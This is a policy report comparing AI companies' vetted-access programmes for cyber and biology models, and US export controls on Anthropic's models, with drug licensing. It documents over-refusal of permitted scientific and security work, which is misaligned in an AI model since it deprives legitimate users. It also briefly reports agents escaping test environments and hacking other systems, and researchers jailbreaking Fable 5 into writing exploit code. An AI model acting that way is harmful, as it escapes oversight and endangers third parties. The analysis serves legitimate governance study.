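Some requests stay blocked in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data, physical damage or extortion, and any with a stated malicious purpose. The programme does not relax the safeguards on biology. Anthropic warns approved users that the models may still refuse some permitted security work.

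Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their data so that it can monitor use, and people review what its automated systems flag. The default storage period for Mythos models is 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption under which Anthropic stores nothing can keep it when they join, which leaves the company with less to examine if it later suspects misuse.

Enforcement of the user limits is partly automatic. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its work areas lose their special access until it removes the extra people. Drug law has no equivalent, because a laboratory's drug safe does not lock automatically when an unapproved researcher joins.

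### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI chose wider access from the start. It launched a pilot in February, and in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) it justified the pilot partly by saying that many models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be available anyway. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April, when about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, OpenAI was adding new tiers for verified users.

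Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red is for advanced security testing and research into new flaws.

The tiers remove different safeguards. OpenAI screens hacking-related requests with filters outside the model and also trains the model to refuse some of them. Blue removes the filters on the models it covers but keeps the trained refusals. For Red, OpenAI has trained separate models that refuse much less.

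OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models would help with advanced hacking, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue may help a great deal with ordinary defensive work, but it made almost no difference on these requests. The most important decision for preventing misuse is therefore whether to admit an applicant to Red.

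The boundary between Blue and Red access also moves as models improve. According to OpenAI, in late November Blue users could get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but needed Red access for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber required further approval, even for organisations that already had Red access.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security work and how they plan to use the models. It then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not say how much each factor counts or what evidence would be enough.

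Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. The reduced safeguards apply only after an administrator enables them and, in most cases, the user selects them. Individuals must protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI says it monitors use but gives few details about how.

### OpenAI's biology programmes

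OpenAI has three routes for biologists:

- Trusted Access for Biology Research lets approved organisations use its general models for legitimate work in the life sciences.
- GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models for the life sciences, available to approved organisations and some university laboratories.
- Rosalind Biodefense gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to teams working on defences against disease outbreaks and biological attacks.

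The first route is closed to individuals. The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a named person to oversee access and watch for misuse by insiders, much as a Home Office application names the person in charge of the drugs. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim because the customer broke the terms.

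OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Applicants must show that their research has a clear public benefit and that they have strong safety oversight and tight access controls. The person applying must also pass a check of their government identity document.

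OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes two tiers: Discovery, for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and Research, for more advanced biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly but does not explain why. It may be relying on closer vetting of the organisations in Research.

Teams applying to the biodefence programme have to make more of a scientific case, describing the project, its budget, how they will share the results and how they will work responsibly. The first partners included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also announced access for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccines.

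OpenAI's approved uses, set out in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. OpenAI's programme is closer to Schedule 2 for most other work, but it is stricter than a Schedule 1 licence would be for this research, which a research-only tier might allow.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists. At the time, its public Fable models were blocking professional questions on biology and drug development.

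### The programmes compared with a drug licence

| | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI's biology programmes | British Schedule 1 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Organisation, or individual in the lowest tier | Organisation, or individual for Blue | Organisation or research team | Organisation at one site |
| Evidence | Identity, type of work and security; proof of skill for higher tiers | Identity, type of work and intended use; standard of proof not disclosed | Identity, research purpose, oversight and security; standard of proof not disclosed | Purpose, staff, premises, supplier and criminal record checks |
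| Conditions | Internal work, unless Anthropic approves a service for customers | Internal work on authorised systems | Approved internal research; biodefence teams may build tools for wider use | Named schedules and activities, secure storage |
| Monitoring | Stored data, automated flags and human review; some exemptions | Yes, but methods mostly not disclosed | Yes, but methods mostly not disclosed | Register and inspections |
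| Revocation | At Anthropic's discretion if it sees a breach of policy | Grounds and procedure not disclosed | At OpenAI's discretion | By the Home Secretary |
| Appeal | None described; applicants can reapply after seven days | None after a failed identity check in August 2026 | No formal appeal described | None, but 30 days to respond to a refusal, then judicial review |

Anthropic's approval covers one account and does not extend to an organisation's other accounts, much as a Home Office licence does not extend to another building. A university with GPT-Rosalind in one laboratory cannot assume that its other laboratories may use it. The companies are more willing than the Home Office to approve individuals, at least for defensive security work. An independent researcher with a paid personal account can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, months after Anthropic judged its predecessor too dangerous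 for general release.

The Home Office inspects premises, but Anthropic's checks are much weaker. It mostly accepts an applicant's statement that it has the required security, including background checks on staff in the higher tiers. Anthropic's software can confirm some settings, such as whether an organisation has turned off the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach the model, but not that the background checks took place.

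AI companies can monitor use far more closely than a drug inspector, who sees a register and a safe only during a visit. They can examine requests on arrival and stop suspicious ones. But they cannot see what users do with the answers outside their systems. If a vetted tester uses a model to build an attack tool and then sells the tool to a criminal, the requests may have looked entirely proper.

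A drug licence limits what a laboratory may hold and usually expires after a year. The AI programmes limit who may use a model and for what types of work, but their published rules give no expiry date for an approval.

The *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* lets the Home Secretary modify or revoke a licence at any time, which is about as much discretion as AI companies give themselves over access to restricted models. But a court can review whether the Home Secretary acted lawfully and fairly, while judicial review does not normally extend to a private company's choice of customers. An applicant rejected by a company would probably have to rely on the contract, which the company wrote, or on general laws such as those against discrimination.

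### The company as licensing authority

In the British drug system, a manufacturer makes the drug, the Home Office licenses and inspects the laboratory, and the MHRA and an ethics committee review any trial. By contrast, an AI company makes and supplies the model, writes the access rules, decides who meets them, checks whether users comply, and earns money from the users it approves.

Speed is the best argument for leaving vetting to the companies. Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed those reviews. A drug licence can take many months. The companies are faster partly because they omit inspections, and a public authority would have to omit them too to match that speed.

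The company also knows the model better than anyone else. It can see which requests cause problems and change the safeguards for one group of users without affecting the rest. It can move a capability between tiers when a new model appears, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas moving a drug between schedules takes legislation. An applicant for one of Anthropic's higher tiers that qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier during the review.

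These rules can change easily, which makes it hard for users to plan. When OpenAI launched Daybreak Red in August, it said approved individuals could use both tiers. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions. OpenAI can also change the terms of its biology programme by posting a new version online, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the programme.

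The companies have published some of their criteria. Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access is more specific than much of what applicants for drug licences get. In October Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organisation away, such as work outside cyber defence, a risk of diversion, or a legal system that could force the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. But these are factors to weigh, and neither company has published its threshold for approval or examples of decided cases, so two similar applicants could get different answers without either finding out.

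AI companies have a financial conflict of interest when they vet users, though it does not always favour approval. Anthropic charges at least $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that go into Mythos 5.2 and $40 for every million that come out, so a heavy user brings in a lot of revenue. The Home Office gets no more money if a laboratory uses more psilocybin. But an AI company that approved a terrorist would face public outrage and probably lawsuits, while one that wrongly refused a researcher would lose little more than a subscription. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and it gives biodefence teams GPT-Rosalind for free.

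Anthropic also has a conflict of interest because it competes with some of the firms that need its approval. It sells a scanning product, Claude Security, that runs on Mythos. A security firm that wants to sell its own service or product using the relaxed safeguards needs Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic is not yet accepting products that let customers give the model their own instructions. There may be good safety reasons for this, since Anthropic cannot vet a customer's customers, but it still means that one competitor decides what the others can offer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power in the industry because they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

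The company also judges how dangerous its own product is, whereas a drug company does not choose the schedule for its own compound. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final model to assess for several other risks but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The critique argues that one was needed because Anthropic's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence.

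A tester refused by either Anthropic or OpenAI can still apply to the other. This protects honest applicants from a single bad decision, but it also gives dishonest applicants a second chance, and neither company's published rules mention telling the other about refusals. A public licensing authority would remove that loophole, but honest applicants would have a harder time getting around a mistaken refusal.

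### Wrongly blocked users

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has approved or refused, so no one can calculate a refusal rate or compare countries. Evidence of wrongful blocking comes mainly from complaints and from the companies' corrections to their safeguards.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change to the filter that sends some biology questions to a weaker model. The change cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic said the change was meant to reduce false alarms, so it evidently thought most of the earlier switches were unnecessary. But many of them involved everyday questions about health or schoolwork, so the figure does not show how many scientists lost useful help.

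Users who pass the vetting sometimes still have their requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model OpenAI offered approved security researchers before GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests in the company's test of advanced hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that these researchers had faced persistent refusals.

Safeguards can also hinder the response to an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes a security company's engineer as saying that responders could not use frontier models to help them. The engineer thought Daybreak Blue would fix this, but it would do so only for organisations that had applied before an attack or could get approval within hours. Vetting customers would not have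 prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

Individual biologists have the clearest complaint. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan said the model blocked the answer when they asked whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. The virologist could not apply for biology access because they were paying for a personal account, as their university had no budget for an institutional one. A doctoral student in the United States, also using a personal account, said they could not use the model for half of their work.

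These accounts are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But OpenAI's general biology programme does accept only organisations, as they complain, and its free plan for university laboratories is limited to the United States. Drug licences also go to institutions, but a British university can apply for a Home Office licence for its researchers without first becoming the supplier's business customer.

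The student suggested a yearly check of each researcher's identity, qualifications and publications. This would help people whose universities have no contract with OpenAI, which already checks individuals for Daybreak Blue. It would be weaker than institutional approval in that nobody at the university would be responsible for supervising the work. That risk may be acceptable for ordinary virology, but it would not be for the most dangerous questions, because a good publication record does not show what someone intends to do.

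OpenAI has also removed access by mistake. In August it said it had found a technical fault in its verification process and had withdrawn Daybreak Blue from the individuals affected. OpenAI apologised for what it called its own error, but the people affected had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. At the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not change or explain the result.

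An independent reviewer could have corrected such cases without slowing the first decision. Companies could also publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, the waiting times and the applicants' countries without giving attackers useful information. The Home Office does not appear to publish comparable figures for Schedule 1 licences either.

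## How governments have licensed access to AI models

The US government began intervening in these company programmes in April 2026. By July it had told Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use two of its models, exempted a list of organisations, and then dropped the requirement. This is probably the closest any government has come to licensing the use of an AI model.

### White House objections to Mythos Preview

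Anthropic had planned to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120. At the end of April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The White House was worried about misuse and thought Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without worsening service for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency.

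The concern about computing power has no parallel in drug licensing. US agencies were already using Mythos Preview, which gave the government a reason to keep other users out that was unrelated to their trustworthiness, whereas the Home Office does not refuse psilocybin to a university because a government laboratory wants it.

Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing went further than that plan and reached 15 countries (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). It is unclear whether the White House had withdrawn its objection by then.

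### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

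The review applies only to "covered frontier models". The order told the NSA and two other agencies to build a classified benchmark for identifying these models, so a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model qualifies. Developers can work with officials to choose the trusted partners, who are meant to use the models to protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", in a passage quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The legal forum Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one anyway, because the order cited no statute that would allow it. Ten days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence under export control law.

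### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic would have to apply to the Commerce Department for an individual licence to give any of them access. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

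American citizens did not need a licence, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. As written, the requirement covered a Canadian repairing a hospital's software but not an American planning to attack that software. Applicants for a Schedule 1 licence, by contrast, must state what they want the drug for.

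Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

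The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that these powers cover everything Lutnick used them for. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere.

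Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The controls lasted only 18 days, which left a court little time to decide.

### The reason for the controls

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not explain what had made this urgent. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

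Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's version of events. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government imposed the controls after learning of Amazon's report.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

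The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if its tests were sound, the government withdrew one model for a capability that many others already had. A law that listed capabilities would have avoided this inconsistency.

### The partial return of Mythos 5

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for three groups:

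- the organisations listed in Annex A to the letter
- those organisations' foreign employees
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

Neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic appears to have published Annex A, so outsiders cannot confirm who was on it. Anthropic describes the recipients only as a set of US organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the administration had not explained how it chose them.

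Mythos 5, the less guarded model, therefore became available again before Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards, and a research-only tier would rest on the same reasoning. But these organisations wanted Mythos 5 to defend working systems, not to do research, so Annex A was closer to Schedule 2 than to Schedule 1.

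### What ended the controls

While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

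Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about readmitting other Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

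The controls thus ended through private negotiation. Axios noted after the partial return that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. The Commerce Department does not seem to have published a standard that another developer could follow.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

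Later that month CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the report.

By early August the White House had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. The framework provides for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before their general release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not publish the framework, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

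### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Because the framework is secret, the public does not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments.

Conner, who works for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument at greater length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now set standards for advanced models, influence who gets them early and affect when the public can use them. Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system but the combination does, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In theory, the administration could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and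 exclude the other.

The June controls were a form of licensing, since Anthropic legally needed a licence. The evidence of licensing since then is more circumstantial. The framework is legally voluntary, but probably much less so in practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news", so the company evidently did not want it. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but it had just seen a rival lose its best product at 90 minutes' notice, so it had good reason to agree.

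### Comparison with a drug schedule

| | Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Drug schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for restricting a model, approving a user or lifting the controls | Detailed in the United States, looser in Britain |
| Expert advice | No review across government agencies | ACMD in Britain, HHS in the United States |
| Research access | No exemption for research | Licence or registration for approved research |
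| Notice | 90 minutes | Usually months |
| Appeal | Private negotiation or a lawsuit | Judicial review in Britain; a hearing in the United States |

**Criteria.** American drug law gives applicants a published test to argue about, "accepted medical use", even if that phrase is vague. Anthropic, by contrast, did not know which jailbreaks would trigger export controls. It has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A public authority could use similar criteria to decide whether to restrict a model.

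*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the whole framework as secretive. Some secrecy may be necessary, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a hacking benchmark if officials published it in full. But officials could still publish the type of harm they test for, the level that leads to a restriction and the evidence that would lift it.

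Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). British ministers must at least consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) on drug controls, and its published advice lets others judge their decisions.

The June letters contained no access route specifically for scientists. A university that wanted to study Mythos 5's dangers had to be listed in Annex A, and a foreign scientist outside the listed organisations had no exemption. Anthropic could have applied for licences to admit particular people, but there is no public record of the Commerce Department granting one.

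The fairest comparison for Lutnick's requirement is an emergency drug listing, which also sacrifices careful review for speed. But emergency listings have a time limit, whereas his requirement applied "until further notice". Listing a new drug also disrupts few lawful users, while Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to its model.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. According to the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

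Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time when AI models can come to pass the hardest hacking tests within months.

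Of the three, the MONITOR Act is the closest to a licensing scheme, but it would license the release of models, much as a medicines regulator authorises a product for sale. The other two would mainly supervise developers. A research-only tier would instead license users, so a university or company could apply for an unguarded model that the public could not have. Transformer does not describe a licence of this kind in any of the proposals.

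Congress could add user licences to a law like the MONITOR Act. The regulator would then approve the guarded version of a model for general release and license the users of the unguarded one.

### European powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

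These powers apply to the companies that supply models. The Commission does not license users, so laboratories do not apply to it for permission to study dangerous capabilities. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

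Those cases may test how the AI Act treats research. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, European law is close to the opposite of a research-only tier. Schedule 1 lets scientists work with a drug under official supervision, while the exemption would leave the most hazardous experiments unsupervised until a company put the model on the market.

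| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Lifted on 30 June | A company's supply of two models to foreign users |
| US voluntary framework | Finished but unpublished | Releases and early users, by agreement |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Developers, with a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Not law | Releases, which would need approval |
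| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers, with a power to block dangerous models |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers and their access to the market |

The June controls came closest to licensing users, because permission depended on who would use the model, but Anthropic would have held the licence rather than the users.

### The objection that vetting is arbitrary

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the government has created something worse than an AI version of the FDA. Anthropic had to bargain in private, and nobody outside knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what later made it safe enough. Londoño considers the FDA slow and sometimes political, but says it has to make technical decisions about specific risks under rules that Congress wrote.

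Londoño also opposes formal vetting in general, because officials could use it to punish companies they dislike and large companies could shape it to suit themselves. The Pentagon provided an example of the first danger earlier in 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Next Web reports that in March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The export controls came from another department and may have had a sound basis, but this history made it harder to trust a decision without published reasons.

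Supporters of licensing draw a different lesson from the same events. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that the voluntary approach failed and that the country needs the formal review body that the June order was written to avoid creating. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June controls the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law.

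Londoño agrees that Congress should replace the current arrangement with a statutory one. Both sides also want published rules and independent checks, but they disagree about whether those would be enough to keep a licensing authority honest. The history of drug scheduling partly supports each side, since the law usually requires a health evaluation but the DEA long used its own definition of accepted medical use.

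### The objection that licensing concentrates power

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restricting access gives too much control to a few companies and agencies. It favours spending the money and attention on making computer systems harder to attack. It cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction keeps the capability from criminals only briefly. Meanwhile, the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

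The cut is a good reason to doubt the government's priorities, but it does not show that access controls caused the underfunding. Restricting a model costs little compared with securing a country's hospitals and power stations, and the government could do both. A six-month delay is also useful if defenders spend it repairing flaws, and Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The argument for delay is weaker for viruses, since vaccines take longer to develop than software patches.

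Stimson's point about power is harder to answer. Annex A gave a strong defensive tool to more than 100 large American institutions, but to no one the government hadn't noticed. A licence open to any qualified applicant would spread access more widely, especially if small laboratories could afford it. But a legal category for restricted models would make restriction seem normal, and officials could later add less dangerous models to it.

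Axios reported that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, and Stimson and War on the Rocks warn that such episodes could push other countries towards Chinese models. A tier that licensed foreign laboratories on the same terms as domestic ones would reduce this problem, though probably not for users in countries the government regards as adversaries.

### Limits under the First Amendment

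The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak. How far this protects an AI model depends on what the law restricts. The algorithms people write probably count as speech, and what people write with a model's help is probably protected too. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because a training process produces them and nobody reads them as a message.

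Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

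The US government's export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a close precedent. They required people to get a licence before publishing some encryption software abroad, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again, so the case did not settle whether such licensing is lawful.

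Licensing can survive a First Amendment challenge if it has enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship to include a quick decision, a prompt court hearing and a censor who bears the burden of proof. Lutnick's June letter met none of these conditions. Congress could write them into a statute, and would probably need to pass one anyway, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance.

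A research-only tier would be easier to defend if it covered access to unguarded models on a company's own computers, because the developer could still publish its findings and users could still write what they liked with the guarded version. A ban on publishing model weights would be harder to defend, particularly if it applied to researchers who share weights so that others can check their work.

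Licence conditions on the research itself could also restrict speech. The DEA can limit how much psilocybin a scientist holds without restricting what the scientist may say about it. With AI, the hazardous material may be the result of the research, such as a method for defeating a model's safeguards. A licence that required scientists to get approval before publishing that method would restrain speech directly, and the government would need strong evidence of the danger to justify this.

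These limits apply to American law. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a British research-only tier would not face the same risk. Judges could declare it incompatible with the right to free expression, but Parliament would decide whether to change it.

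## Whether a licence can be enforced on software

Even a licence that survived a court challenge would achieve little if people could easily get the capability without it. Much of day-to-day drug control depends on drugs being physical objects, which AI models are not.

### Physical and digital control

A laboratory that buys psilocybin weighs it, locks it in a safe and records what it uses. If ten grams arrived, patients have taken six and the safe holds three, an inspector can tell that one gram is missing. Each dose can be used only once, so a thief who takes one gram has only one gram to sell.

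Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. The copy works as well as the original and never runs out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, consists of about three trillion numbers, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

Running a model that size takes specialised computers, which gives a government something physical to control. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggests that companies renting out computing power could extend the checks they probably already make on customers to screen for people likely to misuse AI. But these checks would miss anyone who owned enough hardware or rented it in a country without them.

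A developer that runs the model on its own computers has much stronger control, since it can log every request and cut off access at once. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone at 90 minutes' notice, which is faster than any drug regulator could remove a drug from every laboratory.

| | Psilocybin in a laboratory | Model on its developer's computers | Weights in other people's hands |
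|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Uses up the stock | None | None |
| What the controller can see | The safe and register, during an inspection | Requests and answers, as they happen | Usually nothing |
| Withdrawal | Collect what is left | Switch off access | Impossible once copies have spread |

A licence for an unguarded model should therefore normally give access to a hosted service, not a copy of the weights. This would exclude some useful work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that certain safety research requires the weights themselves, including some of the institute's own. Those researchers could work inside a secure computing environment, like the ones Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for data on dangerous viruses.

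### Theft, release and imitation

Theft is the most damaging form of diversion because the thief gets the newest model immediately and can remove its safeguards. A leak by a lawful holder has the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use, an arrangement close to a research-only licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could no longer restrict them to approved researchers.

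Developers also publish weights deliberately. A licensing law could make it an offence to publish a listed model, but a prosecution would not recover copies that others had already downloaded.

Even perfect security would not keep a capability exclusive for ever, because other developers can train models of their own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple formula:

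p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is what a developer spends on computing for training, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the same money buys more performance, and any given level of performance costs less to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

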